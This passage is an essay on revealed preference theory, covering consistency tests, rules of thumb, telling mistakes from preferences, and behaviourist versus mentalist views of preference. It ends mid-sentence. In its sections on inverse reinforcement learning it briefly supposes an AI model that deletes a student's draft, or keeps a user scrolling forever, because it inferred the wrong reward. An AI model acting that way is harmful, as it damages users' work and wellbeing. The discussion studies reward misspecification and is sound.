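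Some people who maximise utility will never qualify as approximate maximisers, however many of their choices are recorded. A person who wants exactly two apples with every pear always buys them in those proportions. Shuffling identical proportions changes nothing, so every order gets the same score. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such people from their definition of an approximate maximiser. They also describe a couple in which chance decides who does the shopping each time. One partner always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and the other always buys two units of milk for each unit of cereal. Each may be buying exactly what they want, but the household's purchases look random.

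The test can also classify someone as a maximiser when they choose partly at random. Suppose a shopper ignores prices and each day spends a random share of their budget, between 45% and 55%, on apples and the rest on pears. They will still buy more apples when apples are cheap, because the same money buys more, so their purchases will be close to those of someone maximising the number of apples times the number of pears. Cherchye and colleagues use a null hypothesis about random proportions of goods, not random shares of spending, and they note that economists could adapt the test to shares.

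The table shows how GARP and the shuffling test treat different shoppers over a long record with varied prices.

| Shopper | GARP | Shuffling test |
|---|---|---|
| Compares bundles and maximises xy | Passes | Approximate maximiser |
| Spends half on each fruit without comparing bundles | Passes | Approximate maximiser |
| Wants two apples with every pear | Passes | Cannot be told from random |
| Buys two apples with every pear out of habit | Passes | Cannot be told from random |
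| Picks widely varying proportions at random | Usually fails | Usually cannot be told from random |

A more specific theory can be easier to confirm. When Cherchye and colleagues also assumed that each extra unit of money adds the same utility, average scores in the American grocery data fell, but the share of households that qualified rose from 30% to 39%. The shuffled records fitted the stricter theory even worse than the real records.

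### Rules of thumb

In both tests, the shopper who compares bundles gets the same result as the one who spends half on each fruit. Experiments suggest that many people who look like maximisers follow rules of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Geoffroy de Clippel and co-authors, who found that people whose choices were consistent with maximising often relied on simple rules that mimic features of a utility function.

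In an experiment published in 2024, Yoram Halevy and Guy Mayraz let participants choose investments either one at a time or through an interface that applied simple rules. Most preferred the rules. This is some evidence that people's consistency comes from rules, though a participant might have chosen a rule because they had worked out that it suited their tastes. A rule that saves effort and usually gives good results could be a sensible way to pursue what one wants.

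In experiments with two accounts, a common rule is to put the same number of points in each. Someone who always does this will satisfy GARP, because their choices match those of an extremely cautious investor who cares only about the smaller of the two payouts. An economist who took the match literally would conclude that the person is very averse to risk, but the person may have used the rule only to finish the task.

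Chen and colleagues found signs of a similar habit in their second experiment, where some people chose options near the middle of the list when the two prices were close. Of those who did so when investing, 45% also did so when sharing money with a stranger, compared with 20% of the others. A utility function could explain either choice, since a person might both dislike risk and care about fairness. Chen and colleagues think it more likely that people used the same habit because the two screens looked alike. If they are right, consistency scores in different experiments are correlated partly because people handle similar screens in the same way, and not because they have a general ability to maximise utility.

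### Order that comes from averages

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that market demand can look orderly even if everyone chooses at random. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have 20 to spend, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and each shopper is equally likely to pick any bundle on the budget line. Individual shoppers will buy anywhere from 0 to 20 apples. On average, they will spend about half their money on each fruit, and the average purchase will almost always be between 9.5 and 10.5 apples, with about 5 pears. If the price of apples rises to 2, the most apples anyone can buy falls to 10, and the average falls to about 5.

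Someone maximising xy would buy these average amounts. An economist who had only the market totals would find that people buy less of a fruit when its price rises, and that the average basket fits a utility function, although none of the 1,000 shoppers has a ranking. Becker's argument helps explain why economists can often predict how markets respond to prices without knowing how individuals choose. It also means consistent market data are no evidence that any particular person maximises utility. Bronars later used the same random shopper as a benchmark for testing individuals, whose purchases are not smoothed by averaging.

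### Different people who pass as one

Another way to combine people is to put their purchases into a single record, as though one person had made them all. If the record satisfies GARP, one utility function fits everyone in it. In 1995 John Gross applied this test to American household survey data from 1976 and concluded that the households did not share a utility function. But one person with unusual tastes can make a large record fail, so later researchers looked for the largest group that one utility function could fit, or the smallest number of utility functions that could fit everyone.

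With small records, the test has the opposite problem and is too easy to pass. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2026) studied 480 American households that bought groceries in 379 categories over 26 months. Records that combined purchases from two different households satisfied GARP about 99% of the time on average. Because nearly every pair passes, passing can't show that two households have the same tastes.

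Seror confirmed this with simulated shoppers whose tastes were known. One spent a fifth of the budget on the first of two goods, and the other spent four fifths on it. When one purchase was taken from each, even these two shoppers' purchases contradicted each other in fewer than 9% of trials.

Pooling purchases from more households makes contradictions easier to find, because a chain of comparisons can run through several households. Seror repeatedly took a sample of purchases from each household and sorted the households into groups whose combined purchases satisfied GARP. On average, two households ended up in the same group only 37% of the time. This figure isn't the share of pairs with the same tastes, because even shoppers with identical tastes were separated in 44% of trials in the simulations, since other members of a group could keep one of them out.

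The result for pairs of households also applies to a single shopper whose tastes change. If someone valued apples highly on Monday and pears highly on Tuesday, a record of one purchase from each day would usually pass the test. Afriat's theorem then guarantees that one utility function fits both purchases, but the shopper may not have had that utility function on either day.

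## Whether mistakes can be told apart from preferences

Someone can be consistent without getting what they want. Suppose a person opens a social media feed at eleven every night, scrolls for an hour, and says the next morning that they wish they had stopped after twenty minutes. They may want the hour and say otherwise because people disapprove of scrolling. They may want twenty minutes but lack the self-control to put the phone down. Or they may keep scrolling because they expect the next clip to be better than it is. A friend who wants to help should leave them alone in the first case, limit their time on the app in the second, and tell them in the third that the next clips will be worse than they expect.

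Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot show whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake, so every method of telling them apart has to add an assumption.

### One person with two sets of wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, a clip appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next clip without thinking about leaving. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each clip, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Each clip is worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards. The time a clip takes would have been worth W elsewhere.

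The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and the impulsive self then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p). For a user who opens the app, this gives:

**expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

Suppose each clip lasts a minute, v is 4 and W is 1. Two quite different people would then each scroll for an hour on average.

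| | q | p | Minutes wanted | Minutes of overrun | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the hour | 59/60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 180 |
| Wants twenty minutes | 19/20 | 40/41 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

A platform that sees only session length cannot tell these people apart, even if its only aim is to make them happy. If it raises p by making its clips harder to stop watching, the second person's sessions lengthen from 60 minutes towards 80 while their benefit falls from 20 to zero. If p rises any further, they stop opening the app. A platform that measured happiness by session length would see steady improvement until the person suddenly left. But Kleinberg and colleagues do not treat every appeal to impulse as harmful, because session length and benefit can rise together for a while if the more tempting clips are also more valuable.

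In this model, the decision to open the app is more informative than the decision to keep scrolling, because the reflective self decides whether to open it and takes into account that the visit will run too long. Someone who comes back every night must therefore expect the visit to be worthwhile on balance. This inference fails for a person who wrongly believes each night that they will stop after twenty minutes.

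It also fails for someone with false beliefs about the clips. Suppose the feed has twenty clips worth 4 each, followed by forty worth nothing, and the person keeps expecting another good one until they give up at midnight. They too scroll for an hour and get a benefit of 20, but because of a false belief rather than a lack of self-control.

Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This assumption about whose wishes matter will not suit every change of mind. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) considers someone whose preferences change between gathering information and acting on it. The earlier preferences seem the better measure of that person's welfare if temptation caused the change, but the later ones seem better if the cause was illness or parenthood. A record of choices may show that someone's preferences changed without showing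 why.

### Judging welfare when choices conflict

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion in 2009 that does not require anyone to decide which self is the real one. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d stands for conditions that may affect the choice but should not affect welfare, such as which option is the default. If C(X, d) is what the person chooses, the criterion is:

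**A ranks above B if B is never in C(X, d) when X contains both A and B**

This ranking cannot contain a cycle. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, a person offered all three could not choose any of them. So the criterion gives a usable ranking even for people whose choices violate the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), as long as they would choose something from every set of options.

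However, the ranking may have large gaps. Suppose the scroller chooses a twenty-minute limit over an hour of scrolling at lunchtime, but chooses the hour at twenty past eleven. They have chosen each option when the other was available, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. If they never choose two hours when one hour is available, the criterion ranks one hour above two. A friend who followed it would have a reason to stop them after an hour, but no guidance about whether to stop them after twenty minutes.

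Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices made while misunderstanding the options. If the scroller continued at twenty past eleven only because they wrongly expected a friend's post, an economist could discard that choice, and twenty minutes would then rank above an hour. But the economist needs evidence of the misunderstanding that is independent of the ranking. The economist also has to assume that the time of day is a condition of the choice and not part of the option. If scrolling when tired is a different option from scrolling when alert, the lunchtime and evening choices never conflicted, and neither did the diner's choices of stew in the cold and salad in the heat.

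Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences if the economist starts with an explicit theory of the mistakes. For mistaken beliefs, the theory might be that people choose the action a that maximises expected utility according to their own probabilities b, although outcomes follow the true probabilities π:

**the person maximises the sum of b(s) × u(a, s) over all possible states s**

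**their welfare is the sum of π(s) × u(a, s)**

An economist who can learn a person's beliefs from other choices, such as bets, can work out their utility function and then calculate what they would have chosen with accurate beliefs.

Suppose the scroller is hoping for posts from friends and loses 1 unit of value with each minute of scrolling. They stop at midnight, when their bets show that they put the chance of a friend's post in the next minute at one in ten. If they stop when the expected gain from another minute falls to 1, a friend's post must be worth 10 to them. But suppose the true chance was one in five until twenty past eleven and one in fifty afterwards. The expected gain per minute was then 2 at first but only 0.2 later, so by their own standards they should have stopped at twenty past eleven.

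This calculation assumes that the person bets only to win money, not to back their friends out of sentiment, and that false beliefs are their only mistake. If they also lack self-control, they might carry on after the expected gain has fallen below the cost, and the economist would overestimate how much they value hearing from friends. Economists can't draw a conclusion with this approach unless they have a theory of mistakes, and different theories can lead to different conclusions about the same hour.

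### Building known biases into the model

Computer scientists have used a similar approach to infer a person's goals. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warned that a model might predict a smoker's behaviour well without detecting that the smoker wishes to quit. Their own program represents many possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how randomly they act and how they discount the future, and calculates how probable each one is given the observed actions.

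The program allows for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Evans and colleagues call people naive if they do not foresee this reversal and sophisticated if they do.

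In one example, a walker heads towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where they started, so a simple liking for donuts does not explain the route. The program infers that the walker either acts very randomly or is naive and gave in to a temptation they hadn't foreseen. In another example, the walker chooses donuts on two of three trips, and the program still gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. A model that doesn't allow for this kind of inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts.

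Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain a walker's route after seeing the walker go to the café on earlier trips. The participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that people are right about one another. If walkers can also have false beliefs, one who took a long way round to the café might have been avoiding the donuts or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

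Someone who scrolls in the evening but sometimes leaves the phone in the kitchen overnight is behaving like a walker who takes a detour to avoid a donut shop. Leaving it there is better evidence of a struggle with temptation than how long they scroll, though they may just want to charge the phone there.

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future may be unable to work out what would be best for them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved this for hyperbolic discounting and other non-exponential forms. Their example is a person who buys a gym membership and then does not exercise. The same numbers can describe a naive scroller who sets a reminder to stop and then ignores it. In this version, stopping comes one period after setting the reminder, feeling rested comes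 one period later, and the hyperbolic discount parameter k is 1 per period.

| | Wants to be rested | Likes making resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for setting the reminder | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for stopping when it goes off | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for feeling rested | 30 | 0 |
| Value of setting the reminder, with the best plan | 1 | 1 |
| Value of stopping, once it goes off | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total for setting it and stopping | 13 | 0 |
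| Undiscounted total for setting it and ignoring it | −1 | 1 |

Not setting a reminder and ignoring one that has gone off are each worth 0 to both people. The discounted values are therefore the same for both at each decision, so under the noisy-choice formula the first person sets reminders as often as the second and is as likely to ignore them. Yet if the undiscounted total measures welfare, a friend should make the first person stop and let the second carry on.

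### Learning biases from data

If a programmer specifies the wrong bias, a program can infer absurd preferences from a person's choices. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that attributed the delay to a taste for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. An assistant that relied on this inference could delete the draft to let the student enjoy writing it again.

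Shah and colleagues therefore tried to use behaviour to learn the planner, the rule that turns goals into actions. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six kinds either planned perfectly or were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or hyperbolic discounters of the naive or sophisticated kind. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network served as the planner, predicting a person's moves from a map and a reward function.

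In one method, the network learned the planner from 7,000 examples in which the researchers supplied the rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. The other method used 8,000 examples with unknown rewards. It started with a network that had learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by how much reward someone could earn by planning well for the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

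| Method | Average over all twelve kinds of people | Noisy, naive hyperbolic discounter |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Assume noisy planning | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Learn both, starting near perfect planning | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| Learn both from an arbitrary start | 2.6% | 2.6% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But when no rewards were known, the method relied on the assumption that people plan fairly well. Without that assumption, it recovered almost nothing about the rewards, yet it predicted behaviour better. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, the version with an arbitrary start predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near perfect planning. A platform could likewise predict all of a user's scrolling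 and still be wrong about what they want.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because the network was a poor substitute for exact calculation. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. However, the comparison favours the exact planner, because its assumption of perfect planning was correct for those people. Across all twelve kinds of people, it averaged only 71.9%.

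Both learning methods also assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. Someone who cannot put down their phone may be patient about saving money, so their saving habits could be a misleading guide to how they use their phone.

### Mistakes that fade and mistakes that last

The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, which copies a person's latest choice, works well for people who behave badly by their own standards only because they are new to a task. In the simplest case, where the situation never changes and each choice can lose at most 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. If a new user of the feed cuts their sessions from an hour to twenty minutes over a month, the method soon recommends twenty minutes. But if they are still scrolling for an hour after two years, the method treats the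 hour as what they want, because it assumes that mistakes fade with experience.

Some mistakes do not fade with experience. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled people who learn by trying options but misperceive the results. Suppose that 30% of the clips on a feed are good, and a scroller remembers all of those correctly but also remembers half of the dull ones as good, so that 65% seem good. Someone with an accurate memory and a feed on which 65% of the clips are good would learn the same thing. If both start with the same beliefs and explore their options in the same way, they have the same probability of making any given series of choices. However long an observer watches, if they see only the choices, they can do no better than guess which scroller has the faulty memory.

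People with confirmation bias discount bad results more heavily the more they expect good ones, so they may settle on an inferior option and never leave it. Biechy and colleagues showed that an observer can detect a strong bias of this kind by arranging a long run of disappointing results for someone who is already confident about an option. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased person explains the disappointments away and keeps choosing it.

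On the feed, this would mean showing the scroller only dull clips for a while. The test cannot detect every bias. A person who forgets half of the good clips but never mistakes a dull one for a good one would react to the dull clips as an unbiased person does. Biechy and colleagues also leave out self-control, so a person who stayed might have known that the clips were dull but lacked the self-control to leave.

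### Small errors in the model of a person

No model of a person is exactly right, so the effect of small errors matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that if an observer is even slightly wrong about someone's discount factor, the inferred reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. The same holds for any error about how actions lead to results.

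The reason is reward shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the behaviour they lead to. Suppose the scroller's discount factor is 0.90 per minute but the observer believes it is 0.91. The observer could add 910 to the reward for opening the feed, subtract 90 for each further minute on it and subtract 1,000 for closing it. At a discount factor of 0.91 these changes cancel out, so the new reward fits the behaviour exactly as well as the old one. For example, if the scroller opens the feed and stays for ever, the later losses add up to 910 after discounting, which matches the initial gain. At 0.90 they add up to only 810, so opening the feed and staying becomes worth 100 more than before. Even if the scroller would really have been 5 better off without the feed, an assistant that pursued the new reward would try to keep them on it for ever.

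Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead. Someone who slightly likes scrolling and someone who slightly dislikes it will behave almost identically. Skalse and Abate's measure counts mistaking one for the other as a large error because it compares the direction of preferences and ignores their strength. The mistake would do either person little harm. But under the noisy-choice formula, a person who cares a great deal and chooses very carelessly would behave in the same way, and the mistake could harm them a lot. The same measure treats a wrong estimate of the noise as harmless, since that error only multiplies all the rewards by the same number.

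These are worst cases, and they include rewards that few people would find plausible, such as a bonus of 910 for opening an app. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards might help, as long as the true reward is not among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They too found that a small bias, deliberately chosen to cause trouble, could produce a huge error. But they proved that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the difference between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts, where c depends on how strongly choices respond to changes in the reward. The main condition is, roughly, that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. They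 found a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

They tested the idea on simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance, and on ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. An observer who assumed skilled play would misjudge where they were trying to land, but the error shrank as the observer's model of the players came closer to their real behaviour.

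In these tests, the observer was missing only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the proof assumes that the data single out one reward. Skalse and Abate allowed almost any reward function, so the two results are compatible. If an observer already knows that the scroller lacks self-control and wants only to learn how many minutes of scrolling that person would like, a better model of self-control should give a better estimate. It will not help an observer who is still trying to tell apart a lack of self-control, a false belief and a real wish to scroll, since each can fit the behaviour perfectly.

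An observer who knows what mistakes a person makes may even learn more about that person's preferences than if the person planned perfectly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a dangerous hole lies between a person and two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one they want.

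### Evidence other than everyday choices

Since the scroller's nightly hour fits all three explanations, an observer could look for situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

| Test | Wants the hour | Lacks self-control | Expects better clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at random moments whether they want to stop | No | Yes, about two times in three | No |
| Show them what the next forty minutes contain | Carry on | Carry on | Stop |
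| Offer at lunchtime to lock the app after twenty minutes | Refuse | Accept, if they foresee the problem | Refuse |

The two-in-three figure comes from the earlier example, in which 40 of the 60 minutes were unwanted. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little extra data could help a platform learn what kind of content it has.

Using stated wishes as evidence assumes that people know what they want and say so honestly, and Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't. Netflix first used customers' ratings of films but found that viewing behaviour served its business objectives better. But a company can profit from viewing that its customers regret, so this does not show that viewing is a better guide to what they value.

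The wording of a question can also affect the answer. A person may say they want twenty minutes when asked to think about sleep, but an hour when asked to think about their friends. When Merker and colleagues' robot tells people which features to focus on, it treats their answers as if they had considered nothing else. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but the robot will misinterpret them if people also consider the other features.

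Regret comes after the person has seen the clips, so it does not depend on a false forecast of what they would be like. But it is evidence of a mistake only if the person remembers the hour accurately and gives fair weight to the pleasure they had, which someone tired at breakfast may not do. A person can also regret a sensible gamble that turned out badly. Researchers sometimes calculate regret instead of asking about it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines it as what a user lost by following a recommendation, and notes that few studies of recommendation systems take this approach. But to calculate that loss, a researcher must already know how much the user values each option.

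Response times can help show how strong a preference is, because people tend to decide faster when they like one option much more than another. This inference assumes that the person compared the options. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self reacts faster than the reflective one, so a quick swipe to the next clip could come from a strong preference or from a lack of deliberation.

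When a person chooses differently after getting better information, it suggests that the earlier choice rested on a false belief. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that students' educational preferences changed when researchers corrected their inaccurate folk theories. We can conclude that the later preferences are closer to what the students really want only if we assume that the correction changed nothing but their beliefs. A lesson can also persuade, flatter or embarrass people. If the scroller stops after seeing a list of the next forty clips, they may have learned that the clips are dull or felt judged by whoever made the list.

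Taking the lunchtime lock is evidence of a lack of self-control only if the person wants the lock itself and isn't taking it to please whoever offers it. Refusing the lock is weaker evidence, since a naive person would refuse it, believing they could stop unaided. Some people might see the list of clips, refuse the lock, scroll for the hour and sincerely regret it every morning. An observer would have to decide whether to count the wish at midnight or the wish at breakfast, and that depends partly on whether preferences are states of mind or only patterns in choice.

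Mistakes are easier to identify when the observer already knows the goal, as in the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe, where researchers assumed that servers want to win. The observer can then infer a player's beliefs from their serves. Suppose a player serves wide 73% of the time and down the middle 27% of the time, and follows the noisy-choice formula with σ equal to 0.1. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the player must believe that serving wide is about 10 percentage points more likely to win the point. If wide serves are in fact 5 percentage points less likely to win than serves down the middle, according to match records, the player has a false belief. This calculation requires the researcher to know σ and the player to care only about the current point. A player who serves wide to tire an opponent for later in the match may not be making a mistake.

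An observer could similarly offer the scroller a prize for predicting how many of the next forty clips they will enjoy. If the scroller keeps guessing too high when money depends on the answer, they probably guess too high at night as well. But this assumes that people make the same mistakes in both settings. Chen and colleagues found a weak link between shoppers' consistency in an experiment and in a supermarket, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

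## Whether preferences are anything more than patterns in choice

An hour of late-night scrolling can be a mistake only if the person's choices don't match something they want. Many economists deny that the preferences in their models are wants of this kind. For them, preferring tea to coffee means that a person chooses tea, or would choose it, when both are available. If this behavioural view is right, there is no inner ranking for choices to misrepresent, so an economist who finds that a person's choices are consistent has verified everything there was to verify.

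### Preferences as summaries of choice

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the behavioural view in a 2008 essay, "The Case for Mindless Economics", in response to colleagues who use evidence about the brain to study decisions. According to the blog Noahpinion (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer don't mind if an economist borrows an idea from psychology to build a model, but they object to using psychological findings as evidence for or against the model, or to set up a new measure of welfare, such as happiness. They write that economists focus on revealed preference "because economic data come in this form".

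If a theory is only about choices, no brain scan can contradict it. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) accepted this principle, since studying cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he thought Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics a separate subject by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economists already use evidence other than choices, because their theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

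Economists can often predict choices without psychology. Suppose a tax raises the price of a pear from 2 to 2.50. A shopper who has 20 to spend and maximises the number of apples times the number of pears will buy four pears instead of five. A shopper who spends half the money on each fruit without comparing anything will do the same. An official forecasting the revenue from the tax doesn't need to know which kind of shopper is more common.

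Other forecasts depend on what people are thinking. Suppose two shoppers both avoid pears, one because of the taste and the other because of a false rumour about pesticides. Their purchases may be identical for years, but if a newspaper corrects the rumour, only the second is likely to start buying pears. A behaviourist can say that the two always differed in what they would choose after reading the correction. But until someone publishes it, those choices are predictions, and an observer can't see them any more than they can see a ranking in someone's head.

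Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural view without claiming that minds are unobservable or unimportant. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation and after long deliberation. An economist who doesn't specify the mechanism can apply one theory to all these choices, as long as they are consistent. Researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours.

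Thoma also argues that the preferences in these models are too detailed to be states of mind. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting. Her choices fit a single ranking only if the options include the circumstances, such as drinking coffee in the morning when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to anything so specific. The woman likes the taste of coffee and wants to stay calm in meetings, and these ordinary desires explain what she drinks. An economist can use the ranking to infer her desires, but the ranking only describes her choices.

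Thoma's claim is therefore about what economists should mean by "preference". She accepts that people have desires, so an observer could still infer the wrong ones from a perfectly accurate ranking. A stricter behaviourist would say that there is nothing beyond the ranking. On that view, a shopper who always picks the bundle they value least could not exist, because whatever bundle someone reliably picked would, by definition, be the one they preferred.

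The game theorist Ken Binmore applies the behavioural view to the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Binmore interprets the payoffs in a game as describing what the players would choose. If a prisoner would confess on learning that the other had stayed silent, and would also confess on learning that the other had confessed, the theorist gives confessing the higher payoff in both cases. It follows that the prisoner will confess. If the prisoner stays silent, this shows only that the theorist wrote down the wrong payoffs.

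### Preferences as causes of choice

In 1973 Amartya Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to argue against identifying preferences with choices. Suppose both prisoners stay silent out of a sense of duty and serve a year each. Each might still have preferred to go free while the other stayed silent. A theorist who infers their preferences from their silence will miss this, and will not see that they gave anything up. Sen also thought economists trust the consistency axioms because they find them reasonable as claims about preference, not because they have tested them on choices. An economist who stops treating choices as expressions of preference loses that reason for expecting consistency.

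The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, also treats preferences as mental, but on his account duty is less able to conflict with them. He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a judgement that one option is better than another after the person has considered everything they think relevant. If duty mattered most to the silent prisoner, by this definition the prisoner preferred silence. Hausman's view is mental because the evaluation is a state of the person, which leads to a choice only in combination with their beliefs.

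Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, think economists should regard preferences and beliefs as physicists regard electrons. Physicists cannot see electrons, but they regard them as real things that explain what instruments record, not as shorthand for the recordings. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics does not reduce to brain science, but they accuse them of confusing the mind with the brain. An economist can attribute a belief to someone without knowing which neurons are involved, much as a chess player can attribute a plan to an opponent.

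The electron comparison also answers the worry that a theory about unobservable states can't be tested. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that defenders of revealed preference were right to care about testability but wrong to demand that economists avoid subjective states altogether. He thought games showed this mistake especially clearly. Suppose Ann can stay at home or go to the cinema with Ben, who will pick one of two films. Whether she goes depends on how much she would like each film and which one she expects Ben to pick. A theorist has to give her a payoff for each film, although she never gets to choose between them.

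If a preference is only a pattern in choices, using it to explain those choices may be circular, which was Robinson's objection to utility. Vredenburgh (2019), in *Unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not name a cause, and can work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. An astronomer can explain why Mars is in a certain part of the sky tonight by describing its orbit, even though the orbit is just the path of its positions. This is a real explanation, but it is of limited use to someone who wants to change what happens. The astronomer could not predict from the orbit alone where Mars would go if a large comet passed close by. Likewise, a friend deciding whether to help the scroller with information, with a lock on the app or by doing nothing needs to know what is causing the behaviour.

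The tea drinker example shows what the mental view adds. An observer who sees her only on quiet mornings could fit a ranking that always puts coffee above tea. This ranking would summarise her choices so far perfectly, but it would misdescribe whatever in her produces them, because an important meeting would lead her to choose tea. A defender of mental preferences can also use this point against Thoma. If a preference is whatever mechanism makes the woman respond to meetings this way, she has it even on mornings when she never thinks about meetings, and it need not be a detailed conscious attitude.

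### Romeo in the tomb

Hausman uses Shakespeare's Romeo to show that a choice may not match a preference. Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, apparently dead, and drinks poison. She has only taken a sleeping potion and will soon wake. Life with Juliet is therefore available to him and he chooses death, so by the usual definition he reveals a preference for death over life with her. This is wrong, because he wants to live with her and doesn't know that he can. Hausman concludes that preferences influence choices only through beliefs, so a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed.

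One reply is that a single act is too little evidence. *Recontextualizing Revealed Preference Theory* points to Romeo's other choices, such as spending an evening with Juliet when he could have stayed away. If someone had offered him a choice between death and life with her, he would have chosen life. These choices correct the false conclusion that he preferred death to life with Juliet, but they also appear to contradict his suicide in the tomb. To resolve the contradiction, an observer has to suppose either that Romeo's tastes changed or that he thought Juliet was dead.

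The more common reply is to describe the options as Romeo saw them. He thought he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and his act reveals that he preferred death. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this solution and calls it a limited mentalism. On her account, economists may need to know what people believe about their options, but they can still treat a preference as nothing more than a choice between the options described in this way.

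This works for Romeo, but it means that behaviour alone no longer shows what someone chose. Suppose a second man drinks the same poison in the same tomb, knowing that Juliet will wake and wanting to escape her. A witness would see the two men do exactly the same thing. Under the new description they made different choices, and the witness cannot tell which choice either man made without finding out what he believed. The description therefore conflicts with Samuelson's aim of a theory of demand that needed no unobservable concepts, because it relies on beliefs.

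The observer also has to decide which beliefs to include. Romeo believes that Juliet is dead, that the tomb is dark and that he is in Verona. Under Thoma's rule, the description should include any feature the person perceives that would change their choice if they thought it was absent. So the description includes Juliet's death and presumably leaves out the darkness. But Juliet's death would make a difference because Romeo cares about her, so applying the rule seems to require knowing his motives. An experimenter in a laboratory could avoid this circularity by varying one feature at a time and seeing which of them alter the choice, but nobody can repeat Romeo's choice in this way.

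### Working out beliefs and desires together

We cannot infer Romeo's desires from his act without knowing his beliefs, or his beliefs without knowing his desires. Suppose he gives life with Juliet a value of 10, life without her −5 and death 0, and thinks the chance that she will wake is p. Staying alive is then worth 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5, which is negative when p is less than a third. He drinks the poison because he thinks she will almost certainly not wake. A man who wanted to escape Juliet, and gave life with her a value of −5, would also drink it if he were certain that she would wake.

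The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis concluded that an interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together. Davidson took the idea from decision theory. In a passage from 1974 quoted in the lecture slides *What are preferences*, he proposed treating beliefs and the meanings of words as "interrelated constructs of a single theory", as decision theorists already treat values and probabilities. His model was a method that Frank Ramsey had devised in the 1920s, which works like this:

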